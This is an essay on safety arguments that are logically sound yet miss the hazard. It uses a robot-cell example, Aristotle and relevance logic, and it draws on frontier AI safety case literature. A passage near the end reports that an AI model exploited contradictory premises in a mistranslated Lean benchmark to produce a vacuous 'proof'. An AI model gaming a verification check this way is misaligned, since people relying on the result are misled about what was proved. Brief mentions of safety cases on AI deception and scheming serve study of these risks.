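# When a Sound Safety Argument Does Not Address the Hazard

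## Safety arguments, soundness and what soundness leaves out

A safety argument gives premises to support the conclusion that a system is safe in a stated respect. Engineers have long written such arguments in aviation, nuclear power and defence, and AI developers have more recently begun to write them for their own systems. Reviewers usually check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. An argument can pass both checks and still not address the danger that people are worried about.

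A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, gives the US military's definition, "a real or potential condition" that could lead to an accident. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which covers machinery, defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Both definitions concern conditions in the world, such as a worker standing where a crate may fall. A crane's failure to meet a requirement in its design document may be a sign of a hazard, but it is not itself one. The directive also distinguishes hazard from risk, which combines the probability of an injury with its severity.

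A safety case is a structured safety argument, together with its evidence, for a given system, use and environment. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, quote the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules, and critics came to think that this did not make developers look at the safety of the whole system. A safety case therefore has to conclude that the system is safe enough, though it can cite compliance with a standard as support.

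In a safety case, claims are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings, and evidence is the data that supports them, such as test results. The top-level claim is the final conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, whose top-level claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not make attackers any more capable of conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Authors split claims in this way until they reach ones that evidence can support directly.

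### Valid and sound

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. For example, it is valid to argue that every fuse in the panel is rated at 10 amps and this fuse is in the panel, so this fuse is rated at 10 amps. We can tell that the argument is valid without opening the panel, because validity depends on how the premises connect to the conclusion. It would still be valid if an electrician had swapped in a 30-amp fuse, making the first premise false.

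An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. The swapped fuse leaves the argument about the panel valid but makes it unsound, because the first premise is now false. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so soundness seems sufficient.

Safety engineers often use "sound" more loosely, since their evidence comes from measurement and testing, which cannot prove a premise beyond all doubt. In a deductive step the conclusion must follow from the premises, while in an inductive step the premises only make it probable or credible. Barrett and colleagues count a safety case as sound when all its deductive steps are valid and all its inductive steps pass a threshold of probability or credibility that its users set in advance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly defines a sound argument as a valid one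 whose steps are all justified well enough for people to accept them as true. The strict definition is more demanding than these, so if an argument that meets it can still miss a hazard, an argument that meets only a looser definition can too.

### A robot cell

Imagine a robot arm that picks up metal parts and swings them from one table to another. A fence closes three sides of its cell. The fourth side is open so that a worker can reach in, and across the opening runs a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when anything interrupts them. The engineers want to show that the arm cannot hit a worker's hand. They have four premises, all true:

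- A hand can get to the arm only through the curtain, and it breaks the curtain as it enters.
- The curtain is 500 mm from the nearest point that the arm can reach.
- The arm stops 0.2 seconds after something breaks the curtain, and it stays still until the worker has withdrawn.
- A hand moves at no more than 2,000 mm per second.

A hand covers at most 2,000 mm/s × 0.2 s = 400 mm in 0.2 seconds. It is therefore still at least 100 mm from the arm when the arm stops, so no hand reaches a moving arm. The argument is valid and its premises are true, so it is sound.

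Real cells rest on the same arithmetic. The formula in the international standard ISO 13855, as the safety-equipment maker Pilz sets it out in Pilz's *Effectiveness of safeguards using safety distances*, is

S = K × (t₁ + t₂) + C

where S is the distance required, K is the speed of approach (2,000 mm/s for a hand, 1,600 mm/s for a person walking), t₁ is the reaction time of the safeguard and t₂ is the time the machine takes to stop. C is an allowance for how far a hand can get before the curtain detects it, for instance by slipping between two beams. In the imagined cell the two times add up to 0.2 seconds and C is zero, because the hand breaks the curtain as it enters. A real curtain with wider gaps between its beams would still be far enough away as long as C came to no more than 100 mm.

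The stop works by cutting the power, but the gripper needs power to stay closed. When someone or something interrupts the curtain, the jaws open and the part flies off at the speed the arm was moving it. The plant's concern is that a thrown part will hit a person, and the argument about hands does not rule that out. The safeguard makes this hazard worse, because the curtain is usually interrupted by someone reaching into the opening, so the gripper tends to release the part when a person is nearby to be hit.

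The gripper is realistic. In the manual for a robot meant to work alongside people, the manufacturer ABB warns that the gripper is not designed to hold work pieces when power fails (ManualsLib, *Safety risks related to tools/work pieces*). For another robot, the IRB 760, ABB tells designers that grippers must do so. The curtain would not help once the part was in the air, because a light curtain does not stop a part that a machine ejects through the beam (The Safety Mag, *Know the benefits and limitations of light curtains, mats, new technologies*).

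Regulators treat the two dangers separately. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to keep people from reaching parts in motion. The four premises establish this for hands. A different clause, on interruptions of the power supply, requires that no piece held by the machine fall or be ejected. The cell meets the first requirement but breaks the second. It also breaks a third, that a protective device must not create an additional hazard. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA lists collisions with a robot and injuries from projectiles as separate hazards, and names gripper failure as a source of projectiles. It also expects employers to know which safety measure deals with which hazard. An employer who checked this for the light curtain would find that it does not protect people from falling or ejected pieces.

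### Hazard relevance and premise relevance

The robot argument lacks hazard relevance. A conclusion is relevant to a hazard when its truth rules the hazard out or makes it less likely. We can test for this by assuming the conclusion is true and checking how that affects the hazard. If no hand ever reaches a moving arm, a moving arm cannot crush a hand, so the conclusion is highly relevant to crushing. But parts can still fly out of the gripper just as easily, so the conclusion is not relevant to that hazard. It therefore makes little sense to call a safety argument relevant without naming the hazard.

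Premise relevance is a relation within the argument. A premise is relevant when it helps support the conclusion. All four premises about the cell are relevant in this sense. Without the stopping time, for example, nobody could say how far a hand might travel before the arm came to rest. But the argument still does not address the hazard of the thrown part.

A sound argument can also include a premise that is irrelevant to its conclusion. Suppose the engineers fit springs that hold the jaws shut without power, and argue that an emergency stop can no longer release a part. Their premises are that the springs keep the jaws shut, that shut jaws hold any part the cell handles, and that the gripper's manufacturer has been in business for thirty years. This conclusion does bear on the hazard, but the premise about the manufacturer doesn't support it. The argument is still sound, because adding a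 true premise to a sound argument cannot make it unsound.

Idle premises can make a safety argument harder to review. Hawkins and colleagues describe safety arguments with so much material included "just in case" that reviewers lose the link between the argument and the risk. They propose that everything in a safety argument should have a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard. An idle premise does the most damage when it mentions the hazard. For example, the original argument about hands could also include the true statement that the gripper holds its part firmly while the power is on. This statement does not support the conclusion, which concerns only hands, but a busy reader will see the word "gripper" and may well assume that somebody has dealt with thrown parts.

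Safety engineers have catalogued mistakes of this general kind. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, classifies the fallacies that can appear in safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues also found such fallacies in three industrial safety cases and judged their frequency significant. Three cases are too few to establish how common the problem is across industry, but they show that it occurs in practice. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), uses the same scheme, which distinguishes fallacies of relevance, unacceptable premises and insufficient evidence.

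Their fallacies of relevance only partly match the distinction here. One, "using the wrong reasons", is a failure of premise relevance, as in the argument that a drone is safe to operate because it has a high-resolution camera. The name of another, "drawing the wrong conclusion", seems to fit the robot cell, but in its example the conclusion does not follow from the premise that a drone can receive a signal on the ground and "therefore" can receive one in the air. In the robot cell the conclusion does follow, so a reviewer looking only for bad inferences would accept the argument.

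### Ways to miss a hazard

A sound argument can fail to address a hazard in at least five ways, and variations on the robot cell illustrate all of them.

- The conclusion is about something else, as when the engineers prove that hands are safe and the danger is a thrown part.
- Some premises do no work, so the argument appears to cover more than it does, as with the remark about the gripper's firm hold.
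- The argument relies on vacuous satisfaction, which means that a requirement holds only because the situation it speaks of never arises: engineers might prove that "whenever the power fails, the part stays in the gripper" about a mathematical description of the cell in which the power never fails.
- The formal model, which is the mathematical description about which people prove theorems, leaves out part of the world, such as the gripper, or the moon in the case of the missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, whose echoes from the moonrise set off an alarm in 1960.
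- The set of routes to harm is incomplete, as when engineers show that a power cut can no longer release a part and nobody considers worn jaws.

These five overlap. For example, engineers who leave the gripper out of their formal model will probably also reach a conclusion about something else. The five are still worth separating because a reviewer has to look for each in a different place.

AI safety cases can have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues build an illustrative fragment of one, which includes the claim that a novel AI-enabled cyberattack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm within seven days. They note that the fragment could be criticized for considering only monetary harm. An attack that shut down a hospital's systems and killed patients might cost far less than $1 billion, and the claim would still be true.

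This problem differs from unsoundness. If the arm really took 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could travel 600 mm and reach it while it was still moving. That would make a premise false, which someone could discover by timing the stop. If the engineers forgot to state a maximum hand speed, the argument would be invalid, and a careful reader could notice the gap without visiting the factory. Neither check would reveal the danger from the thrown part. Measuring the stopping time more precisely would only make people more confident that a hand can't reach the moving arm.

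Whether an argument is unsound, or sound but irrelevant, depends on how much its authors commit to in writing. In an example diagram from Hawkins and colleagues, the claim that a system is acceptably safe rests on a stated assumption that "all hazards are completely and correctly identified". If the robot engineers had written that assumption and left thrown parts off their list, the assumption would be false and their argument unsound. Because they claimed only that no hand reaches a moving arm, their argument is sound but irrelevant to the plant's worry, even though they overlooked the same hazard. The unsound version is easier for a reviewer to deal with because it contains a false sentence to find.

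Each of these failures seems to involve an invalid inference, such as "no hand reaches the moving arm, so the cell is safe to run", but often nobody writes it down. The engineers stop at their true conclusion, and a manager who has read the proof signs the form. A reviewer who checks every line of the argument will find nothing wrong, because the invalid step was never written. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists an incomplete top-level claim among the faults that outside reviewers reported, and such a claim likewise leaves readers to fill in the rest. Safety engineers can write the missing step as a side-claim, an explicit statement of why the reasons given are enough, and record specific doubts about it as defeaters.

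## Stating the hazard and the conclusion the argument must reach

The robot engineers began with something they could prove about hands and stopped once they had proved it. They would have been less likely to miss the thrown part if they had first described the event that worries people, then written the statement that would be false if that event happened, and only then looked for premises to support it.

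### Working back from a hazard

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes a potential source of harm from the event that can cause the harm. In the robot cell, the source is a heavy part moving at speed in jaws that need power to stay shut. The event is the part's release, and the harm is the injury when it hits someone. Engineers can make the jaws hold, put a solid screen in the way, or slow the arm until a thrown part would only bruise someone. Since the injury is what matters and the remedy might change, the top-level claim should be about the injury, and the claims below it should cover the remedy.

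A reviewer can test a draft conclusion by trying to describe a case in which someone gets hurt and the conclusion is still true. For example, "the gripper does not throw parts" could be true today but false in six years, or true of the tested parts but false of heavier ones. To close such gaps, the conclusion has to specify the system and its boundary, the environment, the harm and its severity, the period, and the probability of harm that people will tolerate.

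The boundary matters because harm usually needs more than one component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a general-purpose AI model cannot produce harm on its own. A model can help a novice develop a biological threat only if the novice wants to do so and can get the materials. The paper therefore builds its argument around the wider system. Its top-level claim is that this system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", which sets the period the argument must cover. The supporting claims address conditions both inside and outside the defined operating context, because systems do not always stay within the context their designers intended.

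Severity is harder to settle. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an early proposal for AI safety cases, define catastrophic harm in terms of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", while Buhl and colleagues consider a broader range of hazards. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving an AI system the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions, and who decides. The question is not purely technical, because a developer who picks a high threshold has an easier conclusion to prove, and the safety case then leaves out harms below that threshold.

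The conclusion must state a tolerated probability of harm because engineers can seldom remove a hazard completely. A conclusion that harm is impossible would usually be false, so a sound argument could seldom reach it. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues note, and regulators, users and developers have to decide how much risk to accept. British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the responsible party stop reducing risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

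In a worked example by Habli and colleagues, a satellite carries a neural network that detects wildfires in its images and alerts a ground station. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce this hazard, the service must locate active fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours of their start, and identify 95% of those that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. Another hazard is a false alert that sends crews to the wrong place, so false alerts must not exceed the current service's average of 52 a month.

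These requirements apply to the whole emergency response service, so a fire that the network detected would still count as missed if the ground station failed to pass on the alert. A fire that burned out between two satellite passes would break the three-hour limit but would not lower the 95% figure, because the instrument never imaged it. A detector that raised an alert for every image could reach 100%, so the service also needs a limit on false alerts.

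### The conclusion for the thrown part

For the robot cell, the engineers might write, "Over the cell's ten years of use in this hall, the probability that a part leaving the gripper injures anyone badly enough to need hospital treatment is at most 1 in 10,000." The figures are invented, and a real plant would have to justify its own.

| Element | In this conclusion | What could slip past without it |
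|---|---|---|
| System and boundary | Arm, gripper, parts, controller, curtain and power supply | A power cut, if the supply counted as someone else's equipment |
| Environment | This hall and everyone who enters it | A part hitting a visitor, if only the cell's operators counted |
| Harm and severity | Injury that needs hospital treatment | A fractured skull, if only deaths counted |
| Period | Ten years of use | Springs that weaken in the sixth year |
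| Tolerated probability | At most 1 in 10,000 over the ten years | A throw every few months, if the claim were only that throws are "unlikely" |

The engineers can now work out how reliable the gripper has to be. Suppose people interrupt the curtain 40 times a day on 250 days a year, which makes 100,000 interruptions in ten years. Suppose also that one released part in ten would seriously injure someone, since there is usually a person at the opening. If p is the probability that the gripper releases its part at any one interruption, the probability of at least one serious injury is at most

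100,000 × 0.1 × p = 10,000p

To keep this below 1 in 10,000, p must be no more than 1 in 100 million. If parts can also escape at other times, p must be even smaller.

Fitting springs that hold the jaws shut without power is an obvious remedy, but the springs must hold during an emergency stop. Say the arm carries a 2 kg part horizontally at 2 m/s and brakes evenly to a halt in the last 0.1 seconds of the stop. It then decelerates at 20 m/s². If the jaws grip the part from the sides, friction has to resist both its weight and its tendency to keep moving, a combined force of

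2 × √(20² + 9.8²) ≈ 44.5 N

If each jaw presses with force F and the coefficient of friction is 0.2, the two jaws supply at most 2 × 0.2 × F of friction, so F must be at least 112 N. Springs chosen to hold the part at rest would need to supply only 49 N, and the part would slip in the situation the engineers fitted the springs for.

The corrected conclusion therefore demands premises that the argument about hands never needed:

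- No part weighs more than 2 kg, and even an oily one has a coefficient of friction of at least 0.2 against the jaws.
- No stop slows the arm at more than 20 m/s².
- The springs press each jaw with at least 112 N throughout the ten years.
- The controller never opens the jaws unless the part is resting on a table.
- Failures of these conditions, together with every other way a part could escape, are rare enough to keep the total within 1 in 10,000.

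Only one of the original four premises, the one about stopping time, is still relevant, and a short stopping time now adds to the hazard. Harder braking protects hands but makes the part more likely to slip. Someone who knew only the argument about hands might shorten the stopping time to improve safety and make it more likely that the part is thrown. The plant needs both conclusions, and its engineers need to check that the premises for both can be true together.

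### Proving something other than the point at issue

Aristotle described the engineers' mistake in a treatise on refutations that only appear to succeed. The mistake's Latin name, *ignoratio elenchi*, means ignorance of what a refutation is, and logic textbooks often call it "irrelevant conclusion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with the claim that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada. A sound argument that Calgary is not the biggest city in Canada does not refute that claim.

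Aristotle had in mind debates in which one person defends a thesis while another asks questions and tries to deduce its negation from the answers. To succeed, the questioner must contradict exactly what the other person asserted, in the same respect, relation, manner and time. Showing that an object is not double another in breadth, for example, does not refute the claim that it is double in length. The elements of a top-level claim serve much the same purpose, since they keep the proof on the same system, circumstances, harm and period as the worry. Aristotle thought these mistakes deceive us because the differences are small and we treat a qualification as though it added nothing. A reader can easily take "the cell is safe for hands" to mean "the cell is safe".

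Scholars read Aristotle's account of *ignoratio elenchi* in two ways. On one reading, it is a separate fallacy, a genuine deduction that happens to be irrelevant. On the other, which Aristotle seems to favour according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a general description of how all the fallacies on his list fail. This leaves the puzzle of why a good deduction of the wrong conclusion would ever look like a success. The encyclopedia suggests that we can add the missing contradiction as a last step, but only by committing one of the other fallacies. Both readings fit the robot cell, where the engineers' document contains only a genuine deduction and the manager who signs the form supplies the bad last step.

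American courts separate these questions when they test evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401 (U.S. Code, *Rules of Evidence*, 2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact "is of consequence in determining the action". The first condition resembles premise relevance, and the second resembles hazard relevance. Suppose a measurement shows that the light curtain stands 500 mm from the arm's reach. This makes it more probable that the curtain protects hands, which matters if a worker sues over a crushed hand. If the worker sues over a blow from a flying part, whether the curtain protects hands is of no consequence, however accurate the measurement is.

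The committee that drafted the rule explained in its notes that relevance is a relation between an item of evidence and a matter to be proved. It set a low standard because one item need not prove the whole case, and it quoted the remark that "a brick is not a wall." A top-level claim must meet a higher standard, since a conclusion that thrown parts are slightly less likely would be relevant to the hazard but could still fall far short of showing that the tolerated probability is met. The notes also discuss evidence whose value depends on another fact. For example, a spoken warning proves that a person had notice only if the person heard it. Similarly, a test of the springs supports the claim about the gripper only if the gripper contains springs of the kind tested.

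In a lawsuit, the legal claims largely determine which facts matter, and the party offering the evidence cannot simply change those claims. In a safety review, however, the developer often writes both the safety argument and the conclusion it has to reach. Unless a reviewer states the hazard independently, nobody applies the second half of the test.

### Whether soundness is enough after all

Let H be the statement that a thrown part seriously injures someone during the ten years. If the engineers have a sound argument for "not H", then no such injury happens. One might therefore object that relevance adds nothing here, and that the engineers simply proved the wrong statement and should prove "not H" instead.

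The philosopher Richard Robinson defended a general version of this position in 1971. Caravello's *Breaking out of the Circle* quotes him as allowing "only two proper ways of condemning an argument". A critic may say that the conclusion does not follow or that he does not accept the premises as true, but not that the argument is irrelevant to somebody's worry.

The objection is logically correct. A sound argument whose conclusion denies the hazard needs nothing else to be relevant to it. If the conclusion gives a probability, such as "at most 1 in 10,000", the guarantee is weaker because an injury could still happen next week, but the argument still guarantees what the plant asked for. The objection also contains good advice for reviewers, who should read the conclusion before they spend a month checking the proof.

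However, checking an argument for soundness does not help anyone choose H. Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer of advanced AI should identify, and they treat the choice of top-level claim as an open problem. Their own illustrative claim is that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support it by examining two examples of hazardous events: the system helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the system deceiving its developers about its aims. A developer who proved that neither would happen would still not have ruled out, say, a catastrophic cyberattack.

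The words in the conclusion can also mean less than a reader assumes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone agrees that murder is wrong but not that capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has assumed the disputed point. Suppose the robot engineers prove that "the cell throws no parts", but count a part as thrown only if it clears the fence. Their conclusion can be true even when a part hits a worker at the opening. Robinson's defender can fairly say that, with this meaning, they have not proved "not H". The conclusion is worded the same under either meaning, and checking the inferences won't reveal the difference. When a term has no definition at all, as with "severe harm" in a safety case from Google DeepMind, each reader has to supply one.

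### "The system is safe, therefore the system is safe"

A sound argument can have clear terms and the right conclusion and still be useless. "The system is safe, therefore the system is safe" is valid because the conclusion repeats the premise. If the system is safe, the argument is also sound and its conclusion is directly relevant to the hazard, but the argument gives nobody a reason to believe that conclusion.

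If two plants each send this one line to an inspector, and only one of them has a safe robot cell, that plant's argument is sound and the other's is unsound. The two pages are identical, so the inspector cannot tell from them which cell is safe.

A safety argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, uses the example "Plato is dead, therefore Plato is dead", which he considers certainly sound and almost as certainly bad. For Ebert, an argument should provide a justification for its conclusion that we may not have had yet, so it fails if we cannot be justified in believing the premises without already being justified in believing the conclusion. The repetition is easier to miss when the wording changes, as in "every hazard is adequately controlled, so the system is acceptably safe". If "acceptably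 safe" just means that every hazard is adequately controlled, the premise and the conclusion are the same claim.

Robinson can reply that one of his grounds for condemning an argument is that the critic does not *accept* its premises, which is different from their being false. The inspector does not yet accept that the cell is safe, so he can reject the argument without saying that it begs the question. This is a good reply, but it implies that soundness is not enough. Whether the inspector ought to accept a premise depends on his evidence for it, and a premise can be true when he has none.

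Another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, answered Robinson with an argument that deliberately repeats its only premise, that begging the question is a fallacy, as its conclusion. Robinson cannot accept this argument, and he cannot complain that it begs the question without conceding its conclusion. Caravello observes that Robinson can deny the premise, as the inspector can. Caravello then constructs a self-referential argument that Robinson can neither accept nor properly condemn. Since it resembles the paradox "this sentence is false", we may learn more from it about self-reference than about begging the question.

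Repetition alone does not make such arguments bad. Caravello cites another of Sorensen's examples, in which the premise and the conclusion are both that an argument typed in black ink exists. When that argument is printed in black, it gives its reader a good reason to believe the conclusion. Sanford holds in *Begging the Question* (1972) that we usually judge whether an argument begs the question by the beliefs of the person, or sort of person, it is meant for. In a safety review, that person is someone who doubts that the system is safe.

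Ebert tries to capture the fault more formally by considering an ideal reasoner who never misses a simple inference. He accepts the awkward result that every argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" begs the question. That would include the argument that if the springs press hard enough, the part stays put; they do press hard enough; therefore the part stays put. This test seems too strict for safety work. An engineer can measure the force of the springs without first knowing whether the part stays put, so the argument can give her a new reason to believe that it does.

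A valid argument gives you no new reason to believe its conclusion if the evidence for a premise already depends on that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) illustrates this with indistinguishable twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, decide that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but her looks support the premise only if you already have an independent reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. If her passport identifies her as Jessica, the same inference does give you a reason to believe the conclusion.

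The robot engineers could make the same mistake with a log. Suppose the controller records "part held" at every stop unless it has ordered the jaws to open. The engineers cite 5,000 such entries to show that the part stayed in the gripper every time, and conclude that an emergency stop has never thrown a part. The entries support this only if the engineers already have reason to believe that parts do not escape without an order, which is what the inspector doubts. A camera pointed at the gripper would give better evidence that the part stayed there, because an escaped part would be missing from the picture whatever the controller had ordered.

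## Using logic to check that the premises do some work

The robot engineers now have a conclusion about thrown parts and a list of supporting premises. Before anyone measures a spring, a reviewer can check whether each premise helps to establish the conclusion. Showing that the argument is valid is not enough, because an argument can be valid even when its premises have nothing to do with its conclusion.

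### How valid arguments can be irrelevant

Suppose an incident report states that the arm was moving at noon and also that it was not. It follows, validly, that the gripper never throws a part. No situation makes the two statements true together, so no situation makes them true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives an argument by the philosopher C. I. Lewis that reaches this kind of conclusion through steps that each look harmless:

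1. The arm was moving, and it was not moving.
2. So the arm was moving.
3. So either the arm was moving or the gripper never throws a part.
4. But the arm was not moving (from line 1).
5. So the gripper never throws a part.

A conclusion that cannot be false follows from any premise. "The fence is yellow, therefore the gripper either will throw a part tomorrow or will not" is valid, although the colour of the fence has no bearing on the gripper. Adding premises to a valid argument also leaves it valid, because an extra premise can only narrow the range of situations in which all the premises are true, and the conclusion was already true in all of those.

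Of these three oddities, soundness rules out only the argument from contradictory premises, because contradictory statements cannot both be true. The argument with a logically true conclusion can still be sound, because its premise that the fence is yellow may be true. An argument can also be sound with an idle premise, such as the true statement that the gripper's manufacturer has been in business for thirty years.

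Even the protection against contradictions depends on somebody noticing them. In 1999 the computer scientist John Rushby published a machine-checked verification of algorithms for fault-tolerant systems that act at scheduled times. One of his axioms limited how far a clock may drift:

(1 − ρ)(t₁ − t₂) ≤ C(t₁) − C(t₂) ≤ (1 + ρ)(t₁ − t₂)

Here C(t) is the clock's reading at time t, and ρ is a drift rate between 0 and 1. The axiom does not require t₁ to be the later time. If ρ is 0.1, t₁ is 0 and t₂ is 10, the difference between the two readings must be at least −9 and at most −11, which is impossible. In *A Note on Inconsistent Axioms in Rushby's Systematic Formal Verification*, Pike (2005) reports finding this and other contradictions when he tried to construct a clock that satisfied the axioms. Rushby's proofs did not depend on the contradictions. But Rushby, the journal's reviewers and many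 researchers who cited the work, including Pike, had missed them, and someone less expert who reused the axioms could have proved anything.

AI systems that write proofs sometimes exploit such mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an olympiad problem about a repeating sequence of letters, translated for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In dealing with the sequence's smallest period, the translation mistakenly allowed a period of 0, since shifting a sequence by nothing leaves it unchanged. This made the premises contradictory, and an AI model derived the contradiction and used it to "prove" the theorem. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem did follow from those premises.

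Logically true conclusions cause trouble in the same field. *Sage* (2026) considers the open question of whether a number with some property exists. If someone translates the question as "either such a number exists or it does not", an automated prover can prove the statement in one line without answering the question. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists conclusions of the form "P or not P" among eleven suspicious patterns, since Lean does not reject a statement for being trivially true.

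Idle premises are common too. *Auditing User-Provided Axioms in Software Verification Conditions* (Jackson, Schanda and Wallenburg, 2013) examined the Tokeneer ID Station, part of a secure system that the US National Security Agency commissioned as a research project. Its engineers had written 107 axioms to help automated provers with 7,001 statements about the program. Jackson and colleagues removed axioms one at a time and checked whether a stronger prover could still prove each statement. They found 50 axioms unnecessary, including all 40 that the engineers had added as hints for an older prover. Two of those unnecessary hints were inconsistent, one because somebody had typed "S_3" instead of "St_3", so including them put a contradiction among the premises.

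### Requiring a shared subject

Classical logic treats "if A then B" as true whenever A is false or B is true. By this rule, "if the fence is yellow, the springs are strong" is true whenever the springs are strong. Logicians call such results the paradoxes of material implication. Lewis proposed a stricter definition, under which A implies B only if A cannot be true while B is false. Under this definition, "the fence is yellow" no longer implies "the springs are strong", but a contradiction still implies every statement, and every statement still implies "P or not P".

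Relevance logic is an attempt to remove these paradoxes by changing the logic. Its founders, Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap, wanted premises and conclusions to have some meaning in common. In the simplest kind of formal logic, a letter called a propositional variable stands for a whole statement, such as *m* for "the arm is moving". Anderson and Belnap required that whenever "A implies B" is a logical truth, A and B share at least one propositional variable. This variable-sharing condition excludes the implication from "*m* and not *m*" to "the gripper never throws a part", and the one from "the fence is yellow" to "the gripper will throw a part or will not".

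Standefer's *Variable-sharing as relevance* quotes Anderson and Belnap, who called variable sharing "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for relevance. One reason it isn't sufficient is the formula "A implies that B implies A". If A is "the springs hold the part" and B is "the fence is yellow", the formula becomes "if the springs hold the part, then the fence being yellow implies that they do". Both sides of the formula contain A, so it satisfies the variable-sharing condition, but the fence is still irrelevant to whether the springs hold the part.

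The condition rules out this formula indirectly if we apply it to a whole logic. Standefer supposes that a logic includes every statement of that form and lets us infer B from A and "A implies B". Let C be one such statement about *p* and *q*, and D another about *r* and *s*. The logic also includes "C implies that D implies C", which has the same form. Since C is a logical truth, "D implies C" must be one too, even though C and D share no variable.

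Variable sharing doesn't rule out every bad principle. A sufficiently weak logic can satisfy it and still include "if A implies B, then B implies A". That principle would let an engineer conclude from "a broken spring releases the part" that a released part means a broken spring.

Logicians have also made the condition stricter. William Parry's logic requires every variable in the conclusion to appear in the premises. *Hyperformalism for Relevant Modal Logics* (2026) studies logics in which the shared variable must also have a matching logical position in the premises and the conclusion.

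### Tracking which premises a proof uses

Anderson and Belnap's other idea was to number the premises and record which ones go into each line of a proof. We can try this on the original robot-cell argument, treating the arithmetic about the hand's speed as a fifth premise.

| Line | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any hand at the arm broke the curtain on its way in | 1 |
| 2 | The curtain is 500 mm from the arm's reach | 2 |
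| 3 | Once 0.2 seconds have passed since a hand broke the curtain, the arm is still, and it stays still until the hand withdraws | 3 |
| 4 | A hand moves at no more than 2,000 mm per second | 4 |
| 5 | Covering 500 mm at no more than 2,000 mm per second takes at least 0.25 seconds | 5 |
| 6 | Suppose a hand is at the arm | 6 |
| 7 | It broke the curtain | 1, 6 |
| 8 | It did so at least 0.25 seconds ago | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
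| 9 | The arm is still | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 10 | If a hand is at the arm, the arm is still | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Line 10 no longer depends on the supposition in line 6, because that supposition is now the "if" clause of line 10. All five premises appear in the last column, so the argument passes. If the engineers added a premise about the manufacturer's thirty years in business, its number would not appear in line 10.

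They could try to make the manufacturer premise count as used by joining it to premise 4 with "and", then separating premise 4 out again so that it carried the numbers of both premises. Anderson and Belnap prevent this by allowing "and" to join two statements only when they rest on the same premises.

The logician Robert Meyer pointed out in 1974 that this approach is circular. The numbers record which premises a proof uses, but the rules of the logic determine what counts as using one. Suppose a logic includes "A implies that B implies A". From A we can derive "B implies A", and from that and B we can derive A again. The result counts as using both premises, although A was enough by itself. Anderson and Belnap regarded their version of the use condition as necessary and sufficient for avoiding the paradoxes, but Øgaard (2019), in *Non-Boolean Classical Relevant Logics I*, proves that classical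 logic satisfies it too. Tracking therefore works only if the chosen logic already leaves out the irrelevant principles.

### Giving up disjunctive syllogism

Mainstream relevance logicians block Lewis's derivation by rejecting its last step, disjunctive syllogism, which infers "B" from "A or B" and "not A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rejection as one of the most controversial aspects of relevance logic.

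Safety engineers often reason by elimination. For example, if a part can escape only over the fence or through the opening, and the fence is too high to clear, then any escaping part must come through the opening. Anderson and Belnap said that this form of inference, disjunctive syllogism, is a mistake "such as only a dog would make". They were discussing an ancient story in which a dog follows an animal to a fork with three roads, smells nothing on two of them, and runs down the third without sniffing.

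However, they did not think this dog was mistaken. They distinguished two meanings of "or". In the ordinary logical sense, "A or B" is true as soon as either half is. In a stronger sense, it means that if A is false, B follows. The layout of the roads supports the stronger statement, and the dog needs only to apply it. The layout of the robot cell supports the engineers' "or" statement in the same way. But in line 3 of Lewis's derivation, the only reason for believing "the arm was moving or the gripper never throws a part" is that the arm was moving. Learning that it was not moving removes that reason and provides no evidence about the gripper.

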